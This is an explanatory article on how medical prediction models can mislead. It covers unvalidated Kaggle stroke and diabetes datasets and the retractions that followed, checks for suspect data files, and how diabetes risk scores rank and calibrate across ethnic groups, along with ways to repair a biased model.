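Suppose someone makes up records for 10,000 patients and labels a patient diabetic whenever age plus BMI exceeds 90. A developer trains a model on 8,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. The test records follow the same rule, so the AUC will be close to 1. A larger test set or repeated splits would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how well the model predicts diabetes in real patients.

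Duplicates make the result look better still, because the model can be tested on rows it was trained on. If a row in the test set has one copy elsewhere in the file, there is about an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. With two copies, the chance that at least one is there rises to about 96%. Removing identical rows may not be enough, because one patient can have several different records. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* acknowledges this problem in a public set of X-rays without patient identifiers, where images of the same person could be in both the training and the test data.

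Even when a dataset is well documented, good results on held-back data aren't enough to show that a model works where doctors intend to use it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a single successful external validation doesn't show this either, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) surveyed 13 years of studies in leading medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4% had tested a system on data from a different setting.

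External validation can also fail if the second dataset is a copy of the first. A developer who trained a model on Kaggle's stroke file and validated it on the Mendeley file could be testing it on its training data.

### What the authors and Kaggle replied

Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. Naeem Ramzan, corresponding author on one of the stroke papers, replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same file. Ramzan called the file "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation".

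*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies and found that 60 of them used the same public file of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. Any error in those cases would affect all 60 studies, so neither the file's wide use nor agreement among the studies is evidence that the patient data are accurate.

Ramzan's argument is stronger for a paper that only compares algorithms. But this paper's title included the "identification of key risk factors for stroke", which requires data from people who really had strokes. Researchers can be more open about using undocumented data. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* explains that its authors could not confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, so they treated them only as a benchmark.

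A Kaggle spokesperson likewise told Retraction Watch that these datasets are for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making", though synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site. Kaggle relies on its users to report where data come from, and the spokesperson said the two files did not break its terms of service. When Gibson complained about the files' misuse, a representative said that Kaggle was working on ways to make synthetic data more visible and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

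Kaggle's position gives little support to authors who recommended their models for patients. One of the two files already carried a notice limiting it to educational use, but researchers ignored it, so a clearer label might work better. Burns, Richardson and Driessens (2024), in *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival and classification models*, put "synthetic" in the title of their heart attack and stroke data, which they made for training analysts. Barnett also blames Kaggle's incentives, since the site gives people who upload popular datasets rankings and badges they can put on a CV.

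### Retractions and removals

*Scientific Reports* retracted Ramzan's paper on 13 April 2026. The authors could not provide any more information about the origin or accuracy of the data, and the editors no longer had confidence in the results, according to the *Retraction Note* to Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026). All five authors disagreed with the retraction. The same journal retracted another stroke paper on 26 May, and Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi also disagreed (*Retraction Note*, 2026). Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, quotes a June notice about a paper that used both the stroke and the diabetes file.

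By 10 July, QUT had counted seven retractions, or about one in 18 of the papers. Springer Nature and MDPI had each published 11 of the papers and Elsevier nine, and all three had told Retraction Watch that they were investigating or would investigate. Gibson and Barnett want journals to attach an expression of concern to every paper and the online calculators to be taken down until someone confirms where the data came from.

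Kaggle has removed a related set of images, though for a different reason. The set's creator claimed that it showed 1,024 different patients with drooping faces. Barnett found duplicates, children, people with Bell's palsy (facial paralysis not caused by a stroke) and several photographs of Sylvester Stallone. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the images to train a system for detecting strokes in real time.

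Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. Barnett then matched four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal. Kaggle took the dataset down after the journal complained about copyright, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on 29 June and withdrew its text to protect the people in the pictures.

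Removing a dataset from one site doesn't remove the copies. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a Kaggle user collected photographs of children from websites related to autism, and more than 90 papers used them. After Kaggle took that set down, its creator put it on Google Drive and other people uploaded copies to Kaggle and elsewhere, according to Smut Clyde. Retracting a paper doesn't remove the copies either, but it does warn researchers who look up the paper.

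The stroke file was still online in late July, and people were still training models on it. One preprint from early July justified its choice of the file by stating that more than 100 research articles had used it. The figure came from a study by Gibson and colleagues, who had reported it as a warning.

Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is enormous or they were "just unlucky". If they choose the 100 at random and find 30 unsuitable for medical research, the true share of unsuitable datasets would probably be between about 21% and 39%.

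### Six checks that take about an hour

A reader with a spreadsheet program can do much of what Gibson and colleagues did. The checks on the numbers can expose a bad file, but they can't prove that a file is good, because cleaning removes the warning signs. For example, *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* describes merging several Kaggle files, deleting the duplicates and filling in the missing values. The merged file would pass two of the checks below whether or not the original patients existed.

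- Source: Look for a named clinic, survey or study, an ethics approval and a person who collected the data. A DOI or a long list of citations is no substitute. If papers that used the file give different origins, treat the origin as unknown.
- Dates: Look for the start and end of data collection, and for whether the predictors came before the outcome. Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi (2026), in *Data from*, describe a file on diabetic eye disease that draws on 40,631 patients whom a large urban public health system saw between January 2015 and December 2017. A reader can compare those patients with the people the system serves.
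- Duplicates: Ignore the ID column and count the rows that are otherwise identical. *Multiclass Diabetes Dataset* reports 174 duplicates among the 1,000 people in an earlier public file, far more than chance would produce in a file of that size with several laboratory results per person.
- Missing values: Count the gaps in each column. If there are almost none, look for an explanation of how somebody filled them or which patients they removed. Daskivich and colleagues provide both the original files and the versions with gaps filled in, so anyone can see what changed.
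- Impossible values: Sort each column and look at both ends. *Predicting Diabetes From Tracking Medical Records* has the same eight predictors and the same kind of false zeros as the Pima file, but 1,168 rows instead of 768, so a reader should find out where the other 400 came from.
- Known associations: Check that variables move together as they do in real patients. A standard conversion formula gives an average glucose of about 126 mg/dL for an HbA1c of 6% and about 212 mg/dL for 9%. Single glucose readings vary a lot, but if people with an HbA1c of 9% have about the same glucose on average as people with 6%, the data are wrong or somebody has scrambled them.

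## How diabetes risk scores perform across ethnic groups

Several research teams have tested published diabetes scores on well-documented samples of people from different ethnic groups. Their results show how well a score works for each group, but seldom why it works better for one than for another.

### Twenty-nine models in Amsterdam

HELIUS is a study of adults aged 18 to 70 in Amsterdam. Its researchers drew a separate random sample of each ethnic group from the city's population register, defining ethnicity mainly by where people and their parents were born. In *Performance of Risk Assessment Models for Prevalent or Undiagnosed Type 2 Diabetes* (2021), Obura, van Valkengoed and colleagues tested 29 models from 25 papers on 21,519 HELIUS participants. Nearly all the models use information a clinic can collect without a blood test, such as age, waist size and family history.

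A participant counted as having diabetes if they had a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L or an HbA1c of at least 7%, took glucose-lowering drugs, or reported a diagnosis. For models meant to find undiagnosed diabetes, the researchers counted only undiagnosed cases. They will have missed some mild cases because their HbA1c threshold was higher than the usual 6.5%.

The table shows the share of each group with diabetes, diagnosed or not, and the AUCs of six of the models.

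| | Dutch | Turkish | Moroccan | African Surinamese | South Asian Surinamese | Ghanaian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with diabetes | 3.9% | 11.4% | 12.4% | 14.4% | 22.2% | 14.4% |
| Dutch model (1999) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Danish model (2004) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Indian model (2008) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| American model (2009) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
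| British model (2010) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Chinese model (2013) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

AUC was lowest, or tied for lowest, among Ghanaian participants in 28 of the 29 models, and highest, or tied for highest, among Dutch participants in 26.

Where a model came from made little difference. The Indian model ranked South Asian Surinamese people by risk less accurately than the Dutch and Chinese models did. Obura and colleagues found no clear pattern when they grouped the models into "Asian", "Caucasian" and "multi-ethnic", but these categories are too broad to reveal much. The "Caucasian" models included some from Kuwait, Oman, Colombia and Mexico, and none of the 29 models came from West Africa.

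Most of the models overestimated risk in every group, especially for people with high predicted risks. All but one failed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in every group, and the exception passed only for Dutch participants. The calibration plots are better evidence of overestimation than these failures, because the test detects even trivial errors when there are thousands of participants. Correcting the models' intercepts to match the share of people with diabetes in Amsterdam improved calibration but did not fully fix it.

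### Why AUC falls among people who are alike

A model can have a lower AUC in one group without being biased against that group, because people with similar predictor values are harder to rank by risk.

A model that uses only age could distinguish some patients at higher risk of type 2 diabetes from those at lower risk. In *Development and validation of QDiabetes-2018 risk prediction algorithm to estimate future risk*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2017) counted new diagnoses of the disease among 8.2 million patients at English general practices. The rate rose from 0.47 per 1,000 people a year at ages 25–29 to 8.81 at ages 70–74, then fell to 6.13 at ages 80–84.

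Suppose a model gives every patient the rate for their five-year age band. Its calibration by age is then perfect, since the predicted and observed rates are the same in every band. Counting each year of follow-up as one person, the AUC works out as follows:

| People in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Aged 25–84 | 0.69 |
| Aged 25–39 | 0.64 |
| Aged 40–59 | 0.58 |
| Aged 60–84 | 0.52 |

The model and its calibration are the same in every row, and only the mix of people changes. Within a single five-year band everyone has the same predicted risk, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

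Suppose two ethnic groups have the same diabetes risk at every age, but one sample covers ages 25 to 84 and the other only ages 40 to 59. The model's risk estimates are equally accurate for both groups, but its AUC is 0.69 in the first and 0.58 in the second. A reader who saw only the AUCs might wrongly conclude that the model works poorly for the second group.

Full models show a similar pattern. QDiabetes, the score Hippisley-Cox and Coupland were developing, ranked risk most accurately among people under 40 and least accurately among those aged 60 or over. The model trained on NHANES and tested on a telephone survey also performed worst among older people. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more like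 one another than the original patients were.

A more varied sample raises a model's AUC. A Chinese model for men had an AUC of 0.64 where it was developed and 0.80 in Amsterdam, and Obura and colleagues suggest that results like this arise because the HELIUS participants were more varied. They did not adjust their comparison of ethnic groups for differences in how varied each group was, so these differences may explain some of the gap between Dutch and Ghanaian participants. Comparing the groups within the same age bands would remove the part of the gap due to age.

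### Black and White adults in the United States

Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues looked at calibration instead in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (2023). They applied three American models to 8,674 White and 1,313 Black adults without diagnosed diabetes who took part in NHANES between 1999 and 2010. Two of the models, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score and the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC) model, use blood tests and body measurements to predict diabetes over eight or nine years. The third, the Prediabetes Risk Test, is the main screening questionnaire in the United States. It gives points for factors such as age, BMI and family history, and five or more points means a high risk of having diabetes or prediabetes.

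NHANES does not follow its participants over time, so the researchers compared each group's average predicted risk with its national rate of new diabetes over the same years. For people surveyed in 1999–2000, the Framingham score predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes within eight years, but the national figures were 5% and 8%. The score overestimated the risk for White adults and underestimated it for Black adults. The other two models overestimated it for both groups.

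| Predicted divided by observed | White | Black | White ratio / Black ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, 1999–2000 survey | 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| ARIC, average of six surveys | 2.31 | 1.22 | 1.9 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test, average of six surveys | 9.51 | 5.05 | 1.9 |

In the last row, "predicted" is the share of adults that the Prediabetes Risk Test flagged, which was about half. Many of them may have had prediabetes, and the test does not predict that everyone it flags will develop diabetes, so the row does not mean that the test overstated anyone's risk ninefold. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either ratio.

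A lack of Black participants in the training data is probably not the main cause of the gap between the groups. According to Cronjé and colleagues, the Framingham score came from a population that was 99% White. In the ARIC data, 15% of the people were Black, and the ARIC model has a term that raises the predicted risk for Black people. If the lack of Black participants were the main cause, the gap should be smaller for ARIC, but it is about the same for all three models.

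Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. The national rates appear to be age-adjusted, meaning they show what each group's rate would be if both groups had the same mix of ages. The researchers do not describe adjusting the predicted risks in this way, and the Black participants were about five or six years younger than the White participants. In the English data above, the rate of new diagnoses is about 40% higher at ages 45–49 than at 40–44. A younger group should have a lower average risk than its age-adjusted rate, so even a perfect model would have seemed to underestimate risk for Black adults.

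Some of the gap could still be real. Black participants had lower levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat, than White participants (an average of 1.1 mmol/L compared with 1.6 in the first survey). The Framingham and ARIC models both use triglycerides to predict risk, so they would underestimate risk for Black adults if the same triglyceride level goes with a higher risk in that group. Cronjé and colleagues suggest that the gap could also arise because the models leave out education, access to health care and other social conditions that affect who develops diabetes.

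### What miscalibration does at a threshold

Calibration has a more direct effect on care than AUC, because a clinic decides whom to test by comparing each predicted risk with a threshold. If a model's predictions for a group are wrong by a constant factor, testing in that group really starts at

true risk at which testing starts = threshold / (predicted risk / observed risk)

Suppose a clinic tests everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, but its model's predictions for one group are only 70% of the observed rate. A person in that group with a true risk of 14% gets a predicted risk of 9.8% and is not tested. The same happens to everyone in the group with a true risk between 10% and 14.3%, the level at which the predicted risk reaches 10%.

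The Framingham ratios for 1999–2000 would have a similar effect if they held across the whole range of risk. At a 10% threshold, a White adult would qualify with a true risk of 7.1%, while a Black adult would need a true risk of 13.3%.

The number of people affected depends on how many are near the threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 have a true risk of 4%, 300 have 8%, 150 have 12% and 50 have 20%. About 72 of them have diabetes.

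| Predicted / observed | People tested | Cases found | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 28 | 7.1 |
| 1.4 | 500 | 52 | 9.6 |

If the model underestimates risk, the clinic misses 18 cases among people it meant to test. If the model overestimates risk, the clinic finds 24 more cases than it would with a well-calibrated model, but it has to run 300 more tests. That is 12.5 tests per extra case, more than the maximum of 10 that a clinic accepts when it sets its threshold at 10%.

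Overestimating the risk for one group can also harm another when tests are scarce. Suppose a clinic serves two groups like the one above, with ratios of 1.4 and 0.7, and has 400 tests. If it tests the people with the highest predicted risks, 350 tests go to the first group and 50 to the second, although the two groups have the same true risks. The clinic finds 50 cases. With a well-calibrated model, it would have divided the tests equally and found 56.

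Some prediction errors do not change a decision. Someone with a true risk of 30% will be above the threshold whether the model predicts 25% or 45%. Obura and colleagues make this point about the overestimation in Amsterdam, much of which affected people whose risks were already high.

In diabetes, a false alarm usually leads only to a blood test or advice on diet and exercise. Cronjé and colleagues mention stress and stigma as possible harms but consider underestimating risk the greater danger. That seems right as long as the clinic can afford the tests.

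### A questionnaire trained only on White volunteers

*Effective questionnaire-based prediction models for type 2 diabetes across several ethnicities* (Kokkorakis, Folkertsma and colleagues, 2023) presents two models that each use ten questionnaire answers. One estimates whether a person has diabetes now, and the other whether they will develop it within eight years. The researchers trained both models on White participants in UK Biobank and tested them on the other ethnic groups in that dataset. They then tested the models in the Dutch Lifelines study, where 98% of participants are White.

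| AUC | Has diabetes now | Develops it within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| White participants, UK Biobank | 0.901 | 0.873 |
| Five other ethnic groups, UK Biobank | 0.855–0.894 | 0.819–0.883 |
| Lifelines | 0.917 | 0.817 |

These results are impressive for models trained only on data from White people. They suggest that the answers associated with diabetes in White people are mostly associated with it in other ethnic groups too.

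But the first model was tested on an easier task than screening. The researchers counted people as having diabetes if they reported it or had a hospital code for it. They removed anyone with a high blood test result but no diagnosis, because no repeat test had confirmed the result. This left out the people a screening programme is meant to find. The number of medicines a person takes was, along with BMI, among the model's most important predictors, so the model may partly be detecting treatment for known diabetes. Kokkorakis and colleagues acknowledge that people who do not know they have diabetes might answer differently, and call for a study of undiagnosed cases.

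Age may also partly explain the higher AUC in Lifelines. Lifelines participants were 0 to 93 years old, while those in UK Biobank were 37 to 73. Children and young adults rarely have type 2 diabetes, so they are easy to rank below older people with the disease.

The paper's main measures also provide little information about calibration. In UK Biobank, about 6% of White participants and 23.3% of South Asian participants had diabetes. South Asian participants were also much more likely to report a diabetic parent or sibling, which could account for some of the difference. Even so, a model without ethnicity as a predictor could considerably underestimate their risk while still ranking them accurately from lowest to highest risk.

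One analysis would have hidden such an error because it in effect used a separate threshold for each ethnic group. The researchers divided each group into high, medium and low risk so that each level contained a third of that group's future cases. To find the first third, a health service would have to screen 7.6% of South Asian participants but only 0.47% of Black participants. A clinic that used one threshold for everyone would get different results, which the study does not show.

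The second model's results for small groups are also uncertain. If people did not develop diabetes, the researchers could include them only if they returned after eight years, which left 67,083 people across both studies. In this group, Black participants developed diabetes at half the rate of White participants (1.4% compared with 2.8%), even though diabetes was more than twice as common among Black participants at the start. The people who returned were probably healthier than those who did not.

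Kokkorakis and colleagues compared their models with two established scores, the Finnish FINDRISC and the Australian AUSDRISK. Their model for identifying people who already had diabetes outperformed both scores in every group. Their prognostic model had a significantly higher AUC than FINDRISC in four of the seven populations and than AUSDRISK in three. It had an advantage within UK Biobank because its developers had trained it on the same questions and kind of label. In Lifelines, it did not correctly reclassify significantly more future cases than either score.

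### QDiabetes and missing ethnicity

QDiabetes uses ethnicity, among other predictors, to estimate a person's ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes. The leading computer systems for UK general practices include it. The outcome it was trained to predict is a diabetes diagnosis in the practice's records. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland developed the 2018 version using data from 1,094 English practices and tested it on data from 363 others.

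They reported the effect of ethnicity as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which otherwise similar people are diagnosed. In the version without blood tests, Bangladeshi women had 6.07 times the rate of the reference group, Pakistani women 3.83 times, Indian women 2.91 times and Black African women 1.33 times. Adding HbA1c to the model cut the ratio to 3.30 for Bangladeshi women and 1.01 for Black African women.

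QDiabetes uses "White or not recorded" as its reference group. Ethnicity was missing for 27.5% of all patients, so almost a third of this group had no recorded ethnicity. If a Bangladeshi woman's correct ten-year risk is 12% but her practice has not recorded her ethnicity, QDiabetes would put it at about 2%. British guidance recommends a blood test at a risk of 5.6% or more, so she would not get one.

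Without blood tests, the model had a C statistic (a measure similar to AUC) of 0.834 for all women. The lowest figure for any ethnic group was 0.776, for Bangladeshi women. Part of this drop is expected, because the ethnicity term helps the model rank women from different groups but not two Bangladeshi women. The 0.776 is also within the range of 0.72 to 0.94 that the researchers would expect across practices. With fasting glucose added, the highest figure was 0.912, for Chinese women.

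On average, the predicted risks were a little low. The model without blood tests predicted that 3.62% of women would develop diabetes within ten years, compared with 4.21% observed, a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.86. At that ratio, the 5.6% threshold corresponds to an actual risk of about 6.5%. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland describe calibration within subgroups as variable, and it tended to be better when the model included fasting glucose.

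The ethnic differences in diagnosis rates may also partly reflect how often patients were tested. Doctors tested glucose and HbA1c more often in every non-White group except Chinese patients, which could make the hazard ratios for these groups too high.

### African and Asian populations

Royce, Cronjé and colleagues (2024), in *HbA1c comparable to fasting glucose in the external validation*, tested four scores on 937 Black adults in South Africa's North West province. All were over 30, spoke Tswana and took no diabetes drugs. About 14% had undiagnosed diabetes according to fasting glucose, and 26% according to HbA1c.

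| Score | AUC, fasting glucose | AUC, HbA1c | Predicted / observed, fasting glucose | Predicted / observed, HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African (Tanzania, Senegal, Guinea) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Finnish, simplified | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| American Diabetes Association | 0.75 | 0.78 | 6.40 | 3.35 |
| Indian | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The African score ranked people at least as well as the others but underestimated their risk the most. The observed rate of diabetes by fasting glucose was more than six times the rate it predicted. The Indian score was much better calibrated for the same people. Part of the underestimation may arise because Royce and colleagues collected cases from three rounds of examinations over ten years, which probably made diabetes look more common than it would in a single round. Family history was missing for almost 40% of participants, and the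 two scores that needed it were tested on only 49 cases diagnosed by fasting glucose.

*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* by Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) compares five models in three cohorts: 1,607 Ghanaians living in Ghana or abroad, 515 Black South Africans in Soweto and 3,044 people in northern Sweden. The outcome was developing prediabetes or diabetes over about seven years in the African cohorts and ten in Sweden.

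Most of the models greatly underestimated risk. The African score predicted only 9% of the observed cases among Ghanaians, 8% in Soweto and 4% in Sweden. This was largely to be expected, because its developers designed it to detect only diabetes, and prediabetes is much more common. The Swedish figure was even lower than the African figures, so the African figures are not evidence of ethnic bias.

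AUCs were also lowest in Sweden, at 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 in Soweto and 0.62 to 0.67 among Ghanaians. Researchers developed four of the five models in populations in Europe or of European descent, so a lack of such people in the training data can't explain the Swedish result. A more likely reason is that ages varied less in the Swedish cohort. The standard deviation of age was 5 years there, 6 in Soweto and 11 among Ghanaians, which is the same order as the AUCs.

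A model's performance can also differ greatly between African cohorts. The Framingham model with blood tests predicted 90% of the observed cases among Ghanaians but only 45% in Soweto. The Soweto researchers used a glucose tolerance test as well as fasting glucose, which finds more cases, and their participants were older and more often obese. After Fortuin-de Smidt and colleagues recalibrated the models to each cohort, the average calibration error was at most 3.4 percentage points in Soweto and 2.3 in the other two cohorts. An earlier study of Ghanaians, *Validation of prevalent diabetes risk scores based on non-invasively measured predictors*, found that models from Kuwait, Oman and Cambridge gave useful risk estimates after the researchers adjusted them for how common diabetes was.

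In China, a local version of the Finnish score was only slightly better than the original. *Adaptation of finnish diabetes risk score for screening undiagnosed diabetes and hyperglycemia* reports AUCs for undiagnosed diabetes of 0.707 for the local version and 0.681 for the original in 7,277 adults. At the best cut-off for each, the local version found 425 of 623 cases, 13 more than the original, and gave 87 fewer false alarms. The local version had an advantage because it was developed on the same data.

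Among university students in Yemen, an Indian risk score did not perform better than the Finnish one, although India is closer to Yemen than Finland is. The Finnish score had an AUC of 0.78 and the Indian score 0.67, with wide confidence intervals (0.68–0.88 and 0.56–0.78), according to *Comparative performance of FINDRISC and IDRS in screening for type 2 diabetes*.

### How much of the difference comes from the training data

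In most of these tests, scores did not work best for people ethnically similar to those in their training data, which suggests that the ethnic make-up of that data is not the main influence on performance. The African score is a partial exception, since it ranked Black South Africans well by risk, but its calibration was the worst of the four.

Risk scores can give very different results even within one ethnic group. Ayensa-Vazquez, Leiva and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement between Type 2 Diabetes Risk Scales in a Caucasian Population*, applied a range of scores to 59,042 White Spanish workers without diagnosed diabetes. The share classed as high-risk ranged from 3.1% to 47.1%, depending on the score. Scores developed in similar populations did not generally agree better with each other than scores developed in different ones. Each score has its own cut-off, which its developers chose for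 a population with a particular rate of diabetes. The researchers did not check who developed the disease, so they could not determine which score was most accurate.

The choice of test used to define diabetes can affect a score's calibration as much as ethnicity does. In South Africa, replacing fasting glucose with HbA1c roughly halved the ratio of predicted to observed cases for all four scores, though the people and their predicted risks were much the same. This difference is about as large as the gap between White and Black adults in the American study.

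Models also become outdated. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients in Britain and Ireland would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline. A diabetes score from the 1990s could be miscalibrated today for every ethnic group, including the one it was trained on.

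To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a group's data, then test both versions on the same people with the same label. UK Biobank would suit this experiment because all its participants answered the same questions in the same period. Kokkorakis and colleagues trained only the version without the other ethnic groups, so we can't tell from their study whether including those groups would have improved the predictions.

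## How a biased model can be repaired

When a model works badly for one group, its developers can collect more data, give some of the existing records more weight, correct the predicted risks or add a predictor. Each repair helps with some faults but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse, so developers should first find out why the model works badly for that group, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in a research summary. It adds that developers may be able to close the gap between groups by improving predictions for the one that fares worse, though this can require new measurements as well as data from more people.

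| Fault | What can help | What won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records from the group | Records from more people like them | Copies of the existing records |
| The same predictor values go with a different risk in this group | A group term, or recalibration for the group | More records, if the model can't tell the groups apart |
| The predictors are only weakly related to disease in this group | New predictors | Recalibration |
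| Doctors missed many of the group's cases | Blood tests for a random sample of the group | Recalibration to recorded diagnoses |
| A predictor is badly measured in this group | Better measurements | Extra weight for the same records |

### A diabetes dataset with balanced groups

AI-READI is an American dataset on type 2 diabetes. Its creators aim to recruit similar numbers of people from each of four ethnic groups and at each of four stages of the disease, from no diabetes to treatment with insulin. Prioleau and colleagues used version 2.0.0, which covers 1,067 people who took part between July 2023 and July 2024 and wore glucose sensors for 11 days on average. Researchers must sign an agreement before using the data.

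If the four ethnic groups were equally represented in that version, each would have about 267 people. UK Biobank is almost 500 times as large but has only 236 Bangladeshi participants.

But a balanced dataset can't show how common diabetes is in each group, because the recruiters decide how many people with diabetes to include. If half of the people in every group have the disease, the groups will appear to have the same average risk, even if diabetes is twice as common in one of them. A developer who trains a screening model on such data has to take each group's rate of diabetes from another source, such as an examination survey.

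### How much more data would close an age gap

Many diabetes models rank older people less accurately than younger ones. When Pall and colleagues tested their model on data from a telephone survey, its AUC was 0.135 lower for older people than for younger people, and it did little better than guessing for the older group.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2024), in *Disparate Model Performance and Stability in Machine Learning Clinical Support for Diabetes*, estimated how much data it would take to close such gaps. In each of nine samples from public datasets on diabetes and heart disease, they compared the oldest two-fifths of patients with the youngest two-fifths. Although the two groups were about the same size, the models ranked younger patients more accurately in seven of the nine samples.

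The researchers then trained models on increasing amounts of data and plotted each group's AUC. They extended the lower curve in a straight line until it reached the AUC of the better-served group. At the highest estimate, developers would need 192% more data from older patients, almost three times as much as they had. This estimate came from a single file of 768 people, evidently the Pima dataset, in which "older" meant 33 to 81 and "younger" meant 21 to 23. For two samples from another diabetes dataset, the estimates were 112% and 129% more. In one heart disease dataset, the curve for older patients had levelled off, so no amount of extra data would have been enough. In two others, developers would need more data from younger patients instead.

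Even 192% may be too low, because learning curves usually flatten as data accumulate, and Chen and colleagues warn that the level they approach is hard to estimate from samples of a practical size. Suppose the AUC for older patients is

AUC = 0.68 − 0.6 / √n

where n is the number of older patients in the training data. With 300 of them, the AUC is about 0.645. If the AUC for younger patients is 0.69, a straight line drawn from that point would suggest that about 770 more older patients would close the gap. In fact the AUC would then be only 0.66, and it could never exceed 0.68.

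Bilionis and colleagues also trained many models on different parts of the same data and checked how often two of them made the same prediction for a patient. In four of the nine samples, including the 768-person file, the predictions differed significantly more often for older patients. More data should reduce this instability, even where it can't close the gap in AUC.

Using data from the Dutch Lifelines study, Vethman and colleagues varied the share of people over 50 in the training data from 0% to 100%, while keeping the total number of people and the share who developed the disease constant. For cardiovascular disease, predictions for older people improved until older people made up about half of the training data. For type 2 diabetes, the AUC was about 0.96 for younger people and 0.94 for older people regardless of the age mix. The gap between people with and without higher education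 didn't depend on the mix either.

Recruiting a larger share of older people would therefore probably not have narrowed the diabetes gap in Lifelines. A larger dataset might have, but this experiment didn't test that because it kept the size of the dataset fixed. The experiment is still a cheap test to run before spending money on recruitment.

### When extra data makes a model worse

The easiest way to get more records is often to borrow them from another hospital. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tried this with models that predict deaths in intensive care. They took 1,500 training records from each of 12 American hospitals and tested each model on other patients from the hospital it was meant for. The results for one hospital were:

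| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The researchers measured similarity by training a program to distinguish between two hospitals' records. The more confidently it could do so, the less similar they considered the hospitals. This measure correlated only moderately (−0.30) with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, but it was more useful than comparing the patients' age, sex and race. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across hospitals, yet differences in racial mix did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer.

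Adding data from the three most similar hospitals had an inconsistent effect on accuracy for the worst-served group. It raised accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital but lowered it from 75% to 50% at another. With 400 test patients per hospital, some of the groups must have been tiny, so chance could explain much of this variation.

Merging sources can also harm a model by creating misleading patterns, according to *When More is Less* (2023). Suppose a developer combines records from a diabetes clinic and a general practice, and only the clinic measures waist size. The model may learn to treat any recorded waist measurement as a sign of diabetes. It would then overestimate risk at any general practice that started measuring waists.

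Hospitals can still benefit from sharing data. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018), which used the same database as Shen and colleagues, found significant gains from pooling hospitals' records and concluded that developing models at single hospitals was detrimental. A developer can check whether other hospitals' records help by training the model with and without them and testing both versions on local patients.

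### Giving rare cases more weight

If developers can't get more data, they can change how much each existing record counts. The usual method gives the sick and the healthy the same total weight:

weight of each record = number of records / (2 × number of records with the same outcome)

In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) used this as one of their baselines. In their breast cancer data, 12.7% of patients died within five years, so each death got a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.127) = 3.94 and each survival a weight of 0.57. An error on a patient who died counted about seven times as much as an error on one who survived.

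The weights also distort the predicted risks, because the model is in effect trained on a population in which half of the patients die. The weights multiply the predicted odds of death by about 6.9, so a patient with a true risk of 5% would get a prediction of about 27%. Anyone who wants to use the predictions as probabilities has to correct them first.

Ordinary weighting gives all deaths the same weight, regardless of the patient's group. Afrose and colleagues proposed a "double prioritized" method, which gives priority to one outcome in one group. To improve predictions for Black patients, for example, they added copies of the records of Black patients who had died to the training data. They did this up to 19 times, trained a model at each step and chose the one that worked best for Black patients on separate validation data. They used that model only for Black patients and repeated the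 process for other groups.

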